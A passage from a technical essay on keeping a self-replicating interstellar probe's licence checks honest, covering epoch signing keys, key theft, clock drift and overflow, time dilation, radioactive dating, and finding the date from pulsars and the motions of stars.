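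Each colony therefore needs its own series of epoch keys, unless the origin uses a puncturable signature scheme, which lets the signer alter its key so that it can no longer sign messages beginning with a chosen string. *Prefix Puncturable Signatures with Smaller Signing Key from HIBS* (2026) contrasts this with forward-secure signatures, which can retire only whole periods. If every licence began with its colony and epoch, then in 2600 the origin could give up the power to license the distant colony for epoch 11 and keep using the same key for Proxima until 3095.

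### The future keys have to come from somewhere

A probe could leave home with the public keys for every epoch it is likely to see. A hundred epochs cover 10,000 years, and at 32 bytes per key the list takes 3.2 kilobytes for each colony. But the origin computes each public key from the matching signing key, so all 100 signing keys, or a seed that generates them, must exist by launch. If the origin keeps only the seed, a single theft exposes the signing keys for every remaining epoch.

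Anderson suggests protecting future periods by keeping their keys in offline storage. The origin could make each key independently, put each in its own vault and open the vault only when the first licences for that epoch are due to leave. But some of the keys have to wait a very long time. Suppose, as before, that each secret has a 5% chance of being stolen in any century, and that there are ten keys, the first of which has to stay secret for one century, the second for two and so on.

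A single seed has about a 40% chance of being stolen over the ten centuries, and the thief gets everything from then on. With ten separate vaults, the tenth alone faces the same 40% risk, and the chance that thieves reach at least one vault in time is 94%. Separate vaults make some loss more likely but limit each theft to one century, which is still long enough for machines that copy themselves in five years to double 20 times.

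The origin can cancel a key that it knows someone has stolen. If it sends the notice before the first licences for that epoch are due to leave Earth, the notice arrives before the epoch opens. The origin can sign this notice with the stolen key itself, as a colony can. Honest copying could continue if the origin kept a spare key for each epoch in another vault and the spare's public half was already on board. The remaining danger is a theft that nobody notices, because the origin would not know to cancel the key.

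The origin could instead create each new signing key shortly before it is needed and announce its public key then, which engineers call key rollover. A thief can't steal future signing keys that don't exist yet, but the probe needs a way to check that each announcement is genuine. If the old key signs the announcement, a thief with the old key can announce a successor too. If a separate announcing key signs it, a thief who takes that key can announce every later signing key.

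According to Cardano's *operational certificate*, each operator keeps a separate, long-lived "cold" key offline and uses it only to certify new working keys. A working key lasts about 93 days, so a thief who steals one can use it for no longer than that. Cardano's *Creating keys and operational certificates* recommends making several backups of the cold key, which guards against losing it but gives a thief more places to steal it from.

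An origin could narrow the problem by committing to one key at a time. The probe leaves with a hash of the first epoch's public key. In each announcement, the origin reveals the next public key, which must match the hash the probe already holds, and includes a hash of the key after that. A thief who copies the working key can't make a probe that has received the genuine announcement accept a different successor, because the probe already holds the successor's hash. The origin needs only one unused signing key at any time, and can keep it in a vault until it is used.

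This has two weaknesses. A probe that missed the genuine announcement may accept a false one from the thief, and will then follow the thief's keys from that point on. A thief who also steals the next key from its vault can do the same to every probe once that key comes into use. The list of keys loaded at launch has neither weakness, since no later message can add a key to it. The origin must choose between guarding many secrets that each open one epoch and a few that can open all later ones.

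### What happens if the probe has the wrong date

A verifier without a working clock can't carry out the last check. If it accepted any licence that correctly matched one of its epoch keys, a thief would need to steal only the easiest of the ten keys and could use it forever. On the assumptions above, the chance of such a theft is 94%, compared with 40% for a single seed, so dividing the calendar among many keys makes the probe less safe when the verifier can't check the date.

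The damage from a wrong clock is proportional to its error. If the clock runs 30 years behind, the probe will accept licences signed with a stolen key for 30 years after that key's epoch ends. If it runs 30 years ahead, a stolen key for the next epoch becomes useful and honest licences for the current epoch stop working, both 30 years early. A thief who holds an old key also has a reason to set the probe's clock back to a time when that key was valid.

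## What a probe's own clock can tell it

Expiring licences and epoch keys depend on the date, but a rough date is enough. Suppose a licence lasts 50 years and the probe's clock is three weeks behind. A thief gains three weeks, and if the machines copy themselves every five years, the thief ends up with less than 1% more of them. A clock one year behind gives the thief about 15% more machines, and a clock five years behind doubles the number. A sensible target is therefore to keep the clock within a year of the origin date.

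### Drift

A clock that steadily gains or loses one part in 1,000, or about 86 seconds a day, will be off by a year after 1,000 years. An ordinary quartz watch is far more accurate. A quartz clock with a steady error of one part in a million would be off by about nine hours over the same period.

A crystal's rate also changes as it ages, so the clock's error can grow. If the rate shifted by a further part in a million every year, always in the same direction, the clock would be out by ½ × 10⁻⁶ × t² years after t years. That is six months after 1,000 years and 12.5 years after 5,000, the working life Freitas hoped a factory might have. A long-lived factory would need a steadier clock or an occasional correction.

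Atomic clocks are much steadier because they keep an oscillator matched to a frequency that is fixed for a given kind of atom. NASA's Deep Space Atomic Clock, which the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built around trapped mercury ions, is about the size of a toaster. It went into Earth orbit in June 2019 and ran until September 2021. Physics Today's *Keeping time in space* (2021) reports that after running continuously for 23 days, it was less than four nanoseconds off a clock on the ground. JPL's *Working Overtime* (2021) describes it as more than ten times as stable as the atomic clocks on GPS satellites.

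JPL's *Deep Space Atomic Clock (DSAC)* (2022) gives the measured change in the clock's rate as 3 parts in 10¹⁶ per day. If that drift continued steadily, the clock would be off by less than two seconds after 1,000 years and about 43 seconds after 5,000.

No such clock would last that long. According to the same JPL results, it would run for more than seven years before its lamp faded or it lost too much mercury vapour, while Physics Today gives three to five years, with a goal of ten or more. At seven years each, a 1,000-year flight would need 143 clocks. Smaller clocks would make it easier to carry spares, and *Micro mercury trapped ion clock prototypes with 10-14 frequency stability* (Hoang, Chung and colleagues, 2023) describes versions that fit in one litre. Since quartz is good enough for the first thousand years, the makers could also give up some precision for a simple clock that lasts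 longer.

Each new clock has to take over the count from an old one while both are running. With at least three clocks running at once, the probe can also spot one that has failed, because its count will differ from the others.

### Losing the count

A clock measures only the time since someone set it. If the counter loses power, the probe can restart the oscillator but cannot tell how long the counter was off.

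Ingenuity, the small helicopter that NASA flew on Mars, lost track of time in May 2022. Dust and cold had left its solar-charged batteries too weak to last the night, so the chip that kept the time shut down and its clock reset. Sunlight powered the helicopter up again in the morning, but according to NASA its clock no longer matched that of the Perseverance rover, which relayed its messages to Earth. The helicopter transmitted when the rover wasn't listening. Controllers regained contact by commanding the rover to listen for almost a whole Martian day.

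Engineers prepared for the same fault in the Opportunity rover after a dust storm cut off its solar power in 2018. According to JPL's *Six Things About Opportunity's Recovery Efforts* (2018), a rover that had lost track of time could guess the time from clues such as an increase in sunlight, and the team on Earth would then reset its clock. Sunrise can indicate the time of day, but not the year. A distant probe would also have to wait decades or centuries for Earth to reset its clock.

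The makers can limit the loss by having the probe save the date to permanent memory every day. After a power cut, the clock would resume from the last saved date, so a probe that had been without power for 40 years would restart with its clock 40 years behind and accept licences that had expired in the meantime. The saved date is only the earliest that today's date could be, so a verifier that restarts should refuse all copying until the probe has found the date in some other way.

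A probe could get the date from a time signal sent from Earth. Bailer-Jones (2021), in *Lost in space?*, a study of how an interstellar craft could navigate by the stars, points out that the craft would have to use its own position to correct such a signal for travel time. A probe 100 light-years away would add 100 years. But the signal would need a signature, and a thief with the right key could sign a false date. The probe could also work out the date from pulsars or the motions of the stars, without a message from Earth.

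### Setting a copy's clock

A newly built probe has no history of its own, so it has to take the date from its parent. If the parent copies its whole memory, including the date, at the start of construction, the offspring's clock will start g years behind, where g is the construction time.

The error also builds up from one generation to the next. With g = 5, the tenth generation would be 50 years behind, the whole length of a 50-year licence. If each new machine started work on its own copy immediately, the newest machines' clocks would never pass the date when the first copy began, and the licence would never expire for them. The parent should set the offspring's clock only after switching it on, then run the two clocks side by side for a while to check that they keep the same rate.

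An offspring also inherits any error in its parent's clock. If the first machine in Ellery's population of 1.6 million were 30 years behind, all its descendants would be too, and their dates would agree. Comparing dates can catch a fault in one machine's clock but not one they all inherited, so each family needs at least one date from outside it.

### Counters that run out of digits

Computers usually store the date as a count of seconds, days or weeks since an agreed starting point. A counter with n binary digits, or bits, can hold 2ⁿ different values, and after the largest it returns to the smallest.

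GPS satellites broadcast the week number as a 10-bit count, which returns to zero every 1,024 weeks, a little under 20 years. The US government's *GPS Week Number Rollover* lists resets in August 1999 and April 2019 and gives November 2038 as the next. A receiver must use other information to work out which 1,024-week cycle it is in, and many devices failed to do so in 2019. The newer GPS signals use a 13-bit count, which lasts until 2137.

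Software can also work out the cycle incorrectly. Some versions of GPSD, a program that supplies computers with the time from GPS, had a fault that would set the date back 1,024 weeks on 24 October 2021. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Bug Fix for the GPS Daemon (GPSD) Software* (2021) warned that time servers relying on it could jump back to March 2002. A probe with this fault would accept any licence that had been valid almost 20 years earlier.

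The year-2038 problem is similar. Many older programs count the seconds since the start of 1970 in a signed 32-bit number, which reaches its maximum on 19 January 2038. According to Kaspersky's *Epochalypse Now*, the clocks on affected computers will then jump back to December 1901 or, in some cases, to 1970. APNIC's *The last time* (2026) predicts little trouble if operators update their systems beforehand, and calculates that a 64-bit counter will last about 292 billion years.

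A space probe may already have been lost to this kind of fault. Engineers last heard from NASA's Deep Impact, which had fired a projectile into a comet in 2005, on 8 August 2013. *NASA declares end to Deep Impact comet mission* (Clark, 2013) reports that its chief scientist, Michael A'Hearn, said the on-board time had overflowed and caused the computer to restart repeatedly. NASA was less certain of the cause.

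National Geographic (2013) reports that, according to A'Hearn, the spacecraft's fault-protection software would have misread any date after 11 August. In *Deep Impact*, a discussion on a time-zone data mailing list, one member noticed that a 32-bit count of tenths of a second since the start of 2000 runs out that day. This explanation for the failure was a guess, but it shows how a design that works for a short mission can fail on a long one.

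An unsigned 32-bit count of seconds lasts only 136 years, but eight more bits extend that to almost 35,000. If the counter returns to zero after reaching its maximum, every old licence eventually becomes valid again, and if it stops there, the last licence never expires. The verifier should therefore refuse all copying once the counter is full.

### Time on a moving probe

Even a perfect clock on a moving probe would show the wrong date. The origin date at any place is the reading of an imaginary clock parked there, at rest relative to the Solar System's centre of mass and synchronised with a clock at that centre. Bailer-Jones similarly imagines an observer at the same point as the spacecraft but not moving relative to the Solar System.

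Einstein's theory of relativity predicts that a moving clock counts less time than the parked clocks it passes. If a journey at a constant speed v takes t years by the origin date, the clock on board counts

τ = t√(1 − v²/c²).

At a tenth of light speed, the square root is about 0.995, so the clock loses half a year per century. The table gives the shortfall for several journeys.

| Journey | Years by the origin date | Years counted on board | Shortfall in years |
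|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light-years at 0.1c | 42 | 41.8 | 0.2 |
| 100 light-years at 0.1c | 1,000 | 995.0 | 5.0 |
| 500 light-years at 0.1c | 5,000 | 4,974.9 | 25.1 |
| 50 light-years at 0.5c | 100 | 86.6 | 13.4 |

A probe that arrives at the 100-light-year colony with an uncorrected clock will accept licences for five years after they expire, enough for one extra doubling at g = 5. At 500 light-years, it will accept them for 25 years after they expire, enough for five extra doublings, or 32 times as many machines. The probe will also refuse each new licence for the first five or 25 years of its window, which interferes with legitimate copying.

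The shortfall almost stops growing when the probe stops. A colony's star typically moves at tens of kilometres per second relative to the Sun, which slows a clock by only a few minutes in 1,000 years.

### Correcting the date from the logged speed

If the probe records its speed throughout the flight, it can undo the effect. For each interval Δτ on its own clock, it adds γΔτ to the origin date, where

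γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

At a tenth of light speed γ is 1.00504, so 995 years on a probe's clock correspond to 1,000 years at home. The clock on Freitas's probe would lose about four months over the whole flight. Nearly all of that loss would come from coasting, because a clock accelerating steadily from rest loses only about a third as much time per year as one already at full speed.

The probe doesn't need to know its speed very accurately. An error δv in the speed changes the corrected date by about τγ³vδv/c². Bailer-Jones simulated a craft that measures the angles between 20 nearby stars to within one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree). The craft's motion shifts the stars' apparent positions, and from those shifts it could work out its speed to within about 2 kilometres per second. Over a 1,000-year flight at a tenth of light speed, a constant error of that size would put the date off by about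 six hours.

Instruments that sense only acceleration would do worse, because small errors add up over a long flight. A constant error of a millionth of Earth's gravity would make the estimated speed wrong by about 300 kilometres per second after 1,000 years, but the date would be wrong by less than three weeks.

The correction needs a continuous record of the probe's speed. Bailer-Jones assumes a craft will not know how its speed has varied since launch, so he treats the date as a seventh unknown, alongside three for position and three for velocity. For a licence verifier, a gap in the speed log matters much less than a gap in the clock's count. If the probe lost a century of speed records and assumed it had been standing still, its date would be half a year out, compared with 100 years if it lost a century of the count.

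A coasting probe can also work out the date after a power cut from the distance it has travelled. If the launch date is in permanent memory, the probe can measure how far it has come, divide by its speed and allow for the time it spent accelerating. A probe 100 light-years out at a tenth of light speed would get the date right to within about 24 days if it knew its speed to within 2 kilometres per second. Bailer-Jones tested his method only out to ten light-years, but he expects it to work over hundreds. The calculation assumes that the probe has kept a steady speed, and it fails once the probe has stopped at a star.

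### Radioactive decay as a clock

Radioactive atoms keep decaying when the power is off. A sample that starts with N₀ atoms has N = N₀e^(−λt) left after t years, where λ is 0.693 divided by the half-life, the time in which half the atoms decay. Each decay leaves a daughter atom of another kind. If the sample started pure and nothing has leaked out, the ratio R of daughter atoms to remaining parent atoms gives the age without anyone having to know N₀:

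t = ln(1 + R)/λ.

Both Voyager spacecraft, which NASA launched in 1977, carry a clock like this. The cover of each golden record has a two-centimetre patch of very pure uranium-238. NASA explains that anyone who found a spacecraft could use the patch to work out how long ago the uranium went aboard, which would check the launch date indicated by a map of pulsars on the same cover.

Uranium-238 decays too slowly to serve as a probe's calendar. After 1,000 years, only one atom in about 6.4 million has decayed. To get the date right to within a year, the probe would have to measure that proportion to one part in 1,000. One daughter atom already present at launch for every 6.4 billion uranium atoms would add a year to the apparent age.

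The half-life matters too, because the calculated age is proportional to it. NASA's description of the uranium patch gives 4.51 billion years, but another NASA page about the record gives 4.468 billion. Using one instead of the other changes a 1,000-year age by about nine years. A half-life that is too short makes the date too early, which is again the dangerous kind of error.

Laboratories already determine when uranium was last purified for nuclear investigators, by measuring the thorium-230 that has built up from uranium-234 since then. In *Validation of reference materials for uranium radiochronometry*, several laboratories tested samples with known production dates, and their results agreed well with those dates. *Certified Reference Materials for U Radiochronometric Measurements* gives purification dates for two older materials, 18 August 1994 and 6 June 1989, with uncertainties of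 116 and 190 days. Those uncertainties are 1% or more of the materials' ages, which are only a few decades. If the uncertainty grew in proportion to age, it would exceed ten years after 1,000 years. It might grow more slowly, since some of it could come from thorium left behind at purification, which doesn't increase with time.

A faster-decaying isotope makes the measurement easier. Americium-241, used in many smoke detectors, has a half-life of about 432 years and decays to neptunium-237, which lasts for millions of years. After 1,000 years there would be about four neptunium atoms for every americium atom left, so stray atoms at launch would hardly matter. For any isotope, a fractional error δR/R in the measured ratio puts the date out by

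δt = (δR/R)(1 − e^(−λt))/λ.

After 1,000 years, a 1% error in the americium ratio shifts the date by five years, and a 0.1% error shifts it by six months. After 5,000 years only about 0.03% of the americium would be left, so a probe on a longer journey should also carry an isotope that decays more slowly.

The sample can also give offspring a date that doesn't depend on the parent's electronic clock. If the parent gives each offspring a piece of its own sample, every piece has the same ratio and therefore the same age. A gram of americium split three ways in each of Ellery's 13 rounds would leave each offspring 0.6 micrograms, which is more than a thousand trillion atoms. A parent that made fresh americium instead would restart the decay clock, so it would have to record the date for the offspring.

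Radioactive decay on a moving probe slows by the same factor as its other clocks. On arrival at the colony 100 light-years away, the americium would show an age of 995 years, so the probe would still need its speed to calculate the five years lost to time dilation.

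## Finding the date from pulsars

A quartz crystal, an atomic clock and a sample of americium travel with the probe, so an accident can destroy them and high speed slows them down. Pulsars can serve as clocks outside the probe. A pulsar is a spinning neutron star, the core left behind when a heavy star explodes, typically with 1.4 times the Sun's mass and a radius of 10 kilometres. It sends out beams of radio waves and X-rays, and an observer in the path of a beam receives a pulse on every turn.

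The energy for the beams comes from the spin, so the pulsar gradually slows down. The pulsar in the Crab Nebula has a period, the time from one pulse to the next, of 33 milliseconds, which grows by 4.2 × 10⁻¹³ seconds every second (Becker, Bernhardt and Jessner, 2013, *Autonomous Spacecraft Navigation With Pulsars*). Over a century that adds 1.3 milliseconds, or about 4%.

A probe can get the date from a pulsar's slowing in two ways. It can measure the period and work out how long the pulsar has taken to slow down that far. This gives a rough date, but it requires only a table of periods from the probe's makers and no record of the probe's flight. The probe can also count pulses, which gives the time to a fraction of a millisecond, but only if it already has a date accurate enough to tell one pulse from the next.

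### The date from the period

If a pulsar slowed at a constant rate, the time since the makers measured its period would be

t = (P − P₀)/Ṗ,

where P₀ is the period in the table, Ṗ (P-dot) is the rate at which it grows and P is the period now. For the Crab, an error of one part in a million in the measured period shifts the date by 22 hours.

The rate changes as the pulsar ages, though. Astronomers describe the change with a braking index, n, which means that the spin frequency falls at a rate proportional to its own nth power. The time is then

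t = [(P/P₀)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1] / [(n − 1)Ṗ₀/P₀].

The simplest theory predicts an index of 3, but according to *The Crab glitches*, a study of the Crab pulsar's first 33 years of records, nobody has found a pulsar with that value. Lyne, Jordan and colleagues (2014), in *45 Years of Rotation of the Crab Pulsar*, measured 2.342 over the whole record and about 2.5 between glitches, which are sudden small jumps in a pulsar's spin rate.

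With a braking index of 2.342, the Crab's period will reach about 46 milliseconds after 1,000 years. A probe that measured this period and assumed it had grown at a constant rate would calculate that 944 years had passed. If the probe used an index of 2.5, it would calculate 1,027 years.

### Fourteen pulsars on a plaque

NASA's Pioneer 10, launched in 1972, carries a metal plate on which 14 lines represent pulsars, each labelled with the pulsar's period as a binary number (Sagan, Sagan and Drake, *A Message from Earth*, 1972). The unit is the period of a radio wave that hydrogen atoms emit, about 0.7 nanoseconds. Anyone who found the spacecraft could estimate its launch date by working out when the 14 pulsars had those periods.

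The three expected a society with detailed records of past pulsar behaviour to recover the year 1971. They thought finders without records of glitches could still get the date to the nearest century or millennium. They were thinking of finders millions of years from now, so these estimates are not forecasts for a 1,000-year flight. They rejected a radioactive time marker because it would have interfered with Pioneer's radiation detectors.

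A probe has the opposite problem, since it has the date of its table and must calculate today's, but the arithmetic is the same. Johnston (2007) tested the method on the version of the map that the Voyager spacecraft carry, using a 2002 catalogue of 1,480 pulsars. He identified all 14 pulsars on the map, and 13 of them gave an average date of 1969.7, with a spread of 1.2 years. This is close to the 1970–71 date that the designers gave for the pulsars' periods.

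The remaining pulsar gave a date of about 1400 BC. Johnston's list attaches this date to PSR 1642−03, but his figures produce it only for PSR 1240−64. The plaque gives that pulsar's period as exactly 0.388 seconds, and Sagan and her co-authors admitted that the zeros after 0.388 implied more precision than they had. The later catalogue gives 0.3885. The difference is about one part in 800, but this pulsar slows so little that the change moves the date by nearly 3,400 years. A probe should therefore compare many pulsars and discard any that disagree badly with the rest.

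### Correcting for speed

Johnston did his test from Earth, but a moving probe receives the pulses at a different rate. A probe flying away from the Crab at a tenth of light speed measures a period 10.6% too long, because each pulse has further to travel than the one before. If it ignored its speed, it would put the date about 270 years too late. A probe flying towards the Crab at the same speed would put the date about 240 years too early, so it would accept licences that had expired more than two centuries before.

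The full relation is

P(measured) = P(t + x/c) / [γ(1 + u/c)].

Here P(T) is the period that an observer at the Solar System would measure at date T, u is the probe's speed towards the pulsar, x is how much nearer the probe is to the pulsar than the Solar System is, and γ is the factor by which the probe's clock runs slow. The probe can't separate these effects with a single pulsar. Its velocity has three unknown components and the date is a fourth unknown, so if it knows its position, it needs at least four pulsars in different directions.

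Pulsars slow at very different rates, which helps in finding the date. The table uses the catalogue values that Johnston lists, and its last column assumes that the probe's speed is known to within 2 kilometres per second, as in Bailer-Jones's simulations of navigation by the stars.

| Pulsar | Period in milliseconds | Growth per century | Error in the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crab | 33.5 | 4.0% | 6 days |
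| Vela | 89.3 | 0.44% | 55 days |
| B1933+16 | 358.7 | 0.0053% | 13 years |
| B1929+10 | 226.5 | 0.0016% | 41 years |
| B1451−68 | 263.4 | 0.00012% | 550 years |

The pulsars at the bottom slow too little to give a precise date, but this makes them useful for measuring speed. B1451−68 slows by only 12 parts in a million over 1,000 years, so a probe that had the date wrong by 1,000 years could still use it to measure its own speed in that direction to within about 4 kilometres per second. With three such pulsars in different directions, the probe could work out its velocity, correct the Crab's period for it, and then find the date to within a couple of weeks.

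### Correcting for position

A pulse reaches a probe and the Solar System at different times. At a colony 100 light-years away in the direction of the Crab pulsar, the pulses arriving today will reach Earth in 100 years, so the pulsar looks 100 years older than it does from home. A probe there using its makers' table without correction would put the date 100 years too late. A probe 100 light-years away in the opposite direction would put it 100 years too early.

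A position error of one light-year along the line to the pulsar makes the date wrong by one year. An error at right angles hardly matters, and errors in between have a partial effect. A probe orbiting a star in its makers' catalogue can look up its position. A probe that lost its clock in mid-flight can't work out how far it has come, but it can get its position from the stars. If it has coasted straight away from the Crab at a tenth of light speed since launch, it has received only 90 years' worth of pulses in every 100 years, so it can divide the elapsed time it reads from the Crab by 0.9.

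Engineers who plan pulsar navigation inside the Solar System treat each pulsar as so distant that its direction never changes. That assumption fails between stars. Johnston lists two estimates of the Crab's distance, equal to about 6,500 and 8,100 light-years. A probe 500 light-years from the Sun, at right angles to the Crab's direction, is slightly further from the Crab than the Sun is, so the pulses reach it after they reach the Sun, by 19 years on the first estimate and 15 years on the second. At 100 light-years the delay is less than a year on either estimate. The makers therefore need a more accurate distance to the Crab before the most distant colony can use the pulsar to date its licences to within a year.

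### Glitches and the age of the table

A glitch speeds up the pulsar, which makes the date look too early. Vela has a large glitch roughly every three years. Each one speeds it up by about two parts in a million and puts the date back by about 17 days. If the probe used the slowdown rate between glitches and ignored the glitches, its date would be about 15 years behind after 1,000 years. The makers should put the long-run average rate in the table instead, because it already includes the glitches.

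The Crab's glitches are smaller. Even a glitch of one part in ten million, which is larger than most, shifts the date by only about two hours. The bigger problem is that glitches change how quickly the pulsar slows afterwards. Lyne and colleagues counted 24 glitches, 15 of them within 11 years. *What brakes the Crab pulsar?* (2015) reports that the braking index changes abruptly at glitches and has ranged from 2.1 to 2.6. *The Crab glitches* put the long-run index at 2.45 using data up to 2002, and about a decade later Lyne and colleagues got 2.342. If the newer figure is right, a probe launched with the older one would have the date wrong by 19 years after 1,000 years.

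The next table shows what a probe would calculate if it assumed an index at either end of that range when the true long-run value was 2.342.

| True age of the table in years | Age with an index of 2.1 | Age with an index of 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 39.9 | 40.1 |
| 100 | 99.5 | 100.5 |
| 1,000 | 960 | 1,045 |
| 5,000 | 4,350 | 5,830 |

The real error would probably be smaller, since the index should average out over many glitches, but nobody has watched a pulsar for long enough to be sure. For short periods, the error grows roughly with the square of the table's age. A table less than a century old meets the one-year target, while a 1,000-year-old table could be wrong by nearly the length of a 50-year licence.

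A probe at a star can keep its table up to date by timing the Crab while its clock is running and saving the results, with the date, to permanent memory. If it then loses power for 40 years, as in the earlier example of a probe that restarts with an old date, it can measure the Crab's period again and recover the date to within about a month. It is still at the same star, so its position and speed have hardly changed and it only has to allow for its orbit. It should check several pulsars in case one has had a large glitch.

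Earth could also send corrections by radio. At a colony directly opposite the Crab, a correction could arrive almost together with the glitch, because the pulses pass Earth on their way there. At a colony 100 light-years away in the Crab's direction, it would arrive 200 years after the colony saw the glitch. Either way, the probe would have to trust a signature on the correction, which someone with a stolen key could forge.

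### Counting pulses

To keep a finer count, the probe predicts when each pulse should arrive. The number of turns since a starting time is

N(t) = νt + ½ν̇t² + ⅙ν̈t³,

where ν is the spin frequency, ν̇ is its rate of change and ν̈ is the rate at which that changes. Before comparing a pulse with the prediction, the probe converts its arrival time to the time when the same pulse passes the Solar System's centre of mass:

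t(Solar System) = t(probe) + x/c + corrections.

The corrections include the effect of the probe's motion on its clock. If the pulse arrives early or late, the clock, the position or the prediction is wrong.

But all the pulses look alike, so the probe can measure only how far the pulsar is through its current turn. *Interplanetary spacecraft navigation using pulsars* (Deng, Hobbs and colleagues, 2013) explains that if the error exceeds half a period, the probe will match the pulse to the wrong turn. For the Crab, half a period is 17 milliseconds, in which light travels 5,000 kilometres. For the fastest pulsar they used, it is less than a millisecond, in which light travels about 230 kilometres. A quartz clock with an error of one part in a million would drift by half a Crab period in under five hours.

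A probe that has lost the date can't recover it by counting pulses, because it would have to start the count from a date estimated from the pulsar's period, and that estimate is off by days or more. Before an accident, counting can show that the probe's clock has started to drift.

*A relativistic navigation system for space* (2011) describes how a craft can work out its position and the time together from at least four pulsating sources. Deng and colleagues simulated this on a flight from Earth to Mars, with an X-ray telescope observing four pulsars every week. Each simulation began with a position accurate to around 100 kilometres. When the craft did not account for its clock's drift, its position was wrong by about 95 kilometres along one axis. When it also solved for the drift, that error fell to about 27 kilometres, and it estimated its clock error to within about 40 microseconds.

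They also simulated a glitch in one pulsar just after launch. The craft could correct for it by finding its position from all four pulsars, then using that position to update the glitched pulsar's table entry. The method needs no message from Earth, but the craft has to detect the glitch.

### Pulsar time and atomic time

The pulsars best suited to counting have periods under about 20 milliseconds. These millisecond pulsars make up about a tenth of the known population, slow very little and rarely glitch. In *Development of a pulsar-based timescale*, Hobbs, Coles and colleagues (2012) combined observations of 19 of them from the Parkes radio telescope in Australia, some spanning 17 years. The recent data agreed with the official timescale based on the world's atomic clocks to within two standard errors, but the two showed marginal differences between 1995 and 2003, when observations were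 sparser.

Hobbs, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *A pulsar-based timescale from the International Pulsar Timing Array*, repeated the work with 48 pulsars, telescopes in Europe, the United States and Australia, and up to 17.8 years of data. The results of two independent methods agreed with atomic time within their uncertainties. In the later data, the team could have detected an error of 450 billionths of a second that lasted six months. They noted that a pulsar timescale might match the best atomic clocks over about 15 years, and that no individual clock is likely to run that long.

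A probe can't work out the year from either timescale. The teams don't know any pulsar's spin rate or slowdown in advance, so they fit both to the atomic clocks and look only at what is left over. A clock that ran fast at a constant rate would go unnoticed. The 2012 paper describes its result as "not an absolute timescale". A probe that carried a table of periods could notice a fast clock, because every pulsar would seem slow by the same proportion.

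Flight tests have so far concentrated on position. In 1999 a US Navy experiment worked out a satellite's position by watching X-ray sources disappear behind the Earth, a method that doesn't work far from a planet. In November 2017 NASA's SEXTANT experiment timed pulses from millisecond pulsars with an X-ray telescope on the International Space Station. NASA reported that it located the station to within 10 miles (16 kilometres) in under eight hours. The telescope took its time from GPS, though, so the test doesn't show that a craft can recover a lost date.

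### Pulsars that a distant probe cannot see

A probe also needs equipment that can detect the pulses. Becker and colleagues calculated that detecting a typical millisecond pulsar by radio in an hour would require a dish about 21 metres across. Bernhardt, Becker and colleagues prefer X-rays because the telescopes can be much smaller (*Autonomous Spacecraft Navigation Based on Pulsar Timing Information*, 2011). A probe that listens for licences from Earth may have a large dish anyway, but it would have to turn the dish away from Earth to observe pulsars.

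X-rays also avoid the delay that thin gas between the stars causes in radio waves. The delay is longest at low frequencies, which smears the pulses. At 1.4 gigahertz, the delay for J1713+0747, the most useful pulsar in the 2019 timescale, is about 34 milliseconds at Earth, or more than seven of its rotations. A probe at another star receives the pulses through different gas, so the delay in its makers' table would be wrong. This could spoil a count of pulses, but it hardly affects a date worked out from the pulsar's period, because a constant delay leaves the spacing between pulses unchanged.

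A pulsar's beam may miss the probe. Sagan and her co-authors included 14 pulsars partly because they suspected that some would not be visible from everywhere. The Crab is so distant that a probe 500 light-years from the Sun would see it from an angle at most about four degrees different from ours, so the probe has a good chance of staying in the beam. B1929+10 is only about 550 light-years from us according to Johnston's catalogue values, so a probe 500 light-years off to the side would see it from an angle more than 40 degrees different and might receive no pulses.

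The 2019 team found that only a few bright, nearby pulsars contribute much to their timescale, and these are the kind a distant colony is most likely to lose. Its probes might find others whose beams miss Earth. The makers couldn't have included those in the table at launch, but a probe that arrived with a working clock could time them and pass the results to its offspring.

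## Finding the date from the motions of stars

A probe can also find the date with a small camera, because the stars move. If its makers supply a catalogue of star positions and velocities, the probe can calculate the date when the stars would appear where it sees them.

Astronomers call a star's own movement across the sky its proper motion. Barnard's star has the largest, about 10.4 arcseconds a year (González Hernández, Suárez Mascareño and colleagues, 2024, *A sub-Earth-mass planet orbiting Barnard's star*). A probe that knows its own position and measures the star's direction to within one arcsecond can find the date to within about a tenth of a year.

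The probe's position matters because of parallax, the change in a star's direction when the observer moves sideways. A move of one astronomical unit (au), the distance from the Earth to the Sun, shifts a star 3.26 light-years away by one arcsecond. The probe's speed matters too, because a moving observer sees every star displaced towards the direction of travel, an effect called aberration. At a tenth of light speed, aberration can shift a star by 5.7 degrees, about as far as Barnard's star moves across the sky in 2,000 years at its present rate.

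The table shows how much each kind of error changes the date. The values for Wolf 359 and Proxima come from *A Demonstration of Interstellar Navigation Using New Horizons* (Lauer, Munro and colleagues, 2025), which used photographs of both stars taken from a distant spacecraft.

| Star | Distance in light-years | Arcseconds moved per year | Date error if the direction is wrong by 1 arcsecond | Date error if the probe's position is wrong by 1 au |
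|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnard's star | 6.0 | 10.4 | 35 days | up to 19 days |
| Wolf 359 | 7.9 | 4.7 | 77 days | up to 32 days |
| Proxima | 4.2 | 3.9 | 95 days | up to 74 days |

A probe travelling at a tenth of light speed covers 17 au a day. If its estimate of its position is off by that distance, the date it calculates from the motion of Barnard's star could be wrong by 11 months. A probe in flight therefore has to work out its position, speed and date together.

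### Dating old star maps

Historians dating old star catalogues have an easier problem, since they know the observers were on Earth. *Speed-Error Cross-Correlation Dating of Ancient Star Catalogues, with Application to the Almagest* (Baiget Orts, 2026) calculates where the stars stood in each year from 600 BC to AD 1900, then looks for the year in which the fast-moving stars fit the catalogue no worse than the slow ones.

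He tested the method on Tycho Brahe's catalogue, observed between 1576 and 1597. The stars' latitudes gave 1570 and their longitudes 1547. For Ulugh Beg's catalogue, made in Samarkand in 1437, the longitudes gave 1452, but the latitudes gave 1177, 260 years too early. He attributes the early date to errors in the catalogue that change gradually across the sky. These cancelled in the longitude test, which compared neighbouring stars, but not in the latitude test.

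A probe's instruments would be far more accurate. In simulated catalogues with errors of about 25 arcminutes, the dates varied by 170 to 180 years. If that variation shrank in proportion to the errors, errors of one arcsecond would make the dates vary by about six weeks. But a distorted camera that misplaced all the stars in one part of the sky could still skew the probe's date, just as Ulugh Beg's latitudes skewed the calculation.

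### Solving for position, speed and date together

Bailer-Jones worked out how a craft could do this without any signal from home. It measures the angle between a reference star, for which he uses the Sun, and each of several other stars, much as a sailor uses a sextant. Ten stars give nine angles. From these the craft has to find the seven numbers that give its position, its velocity and the origin date. It

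1. guesses all seven;
2. works out the direction and distance of each star from the guessed position on the guessed date;
3. shifts the directions to allow for aberration at the guessed velocity;
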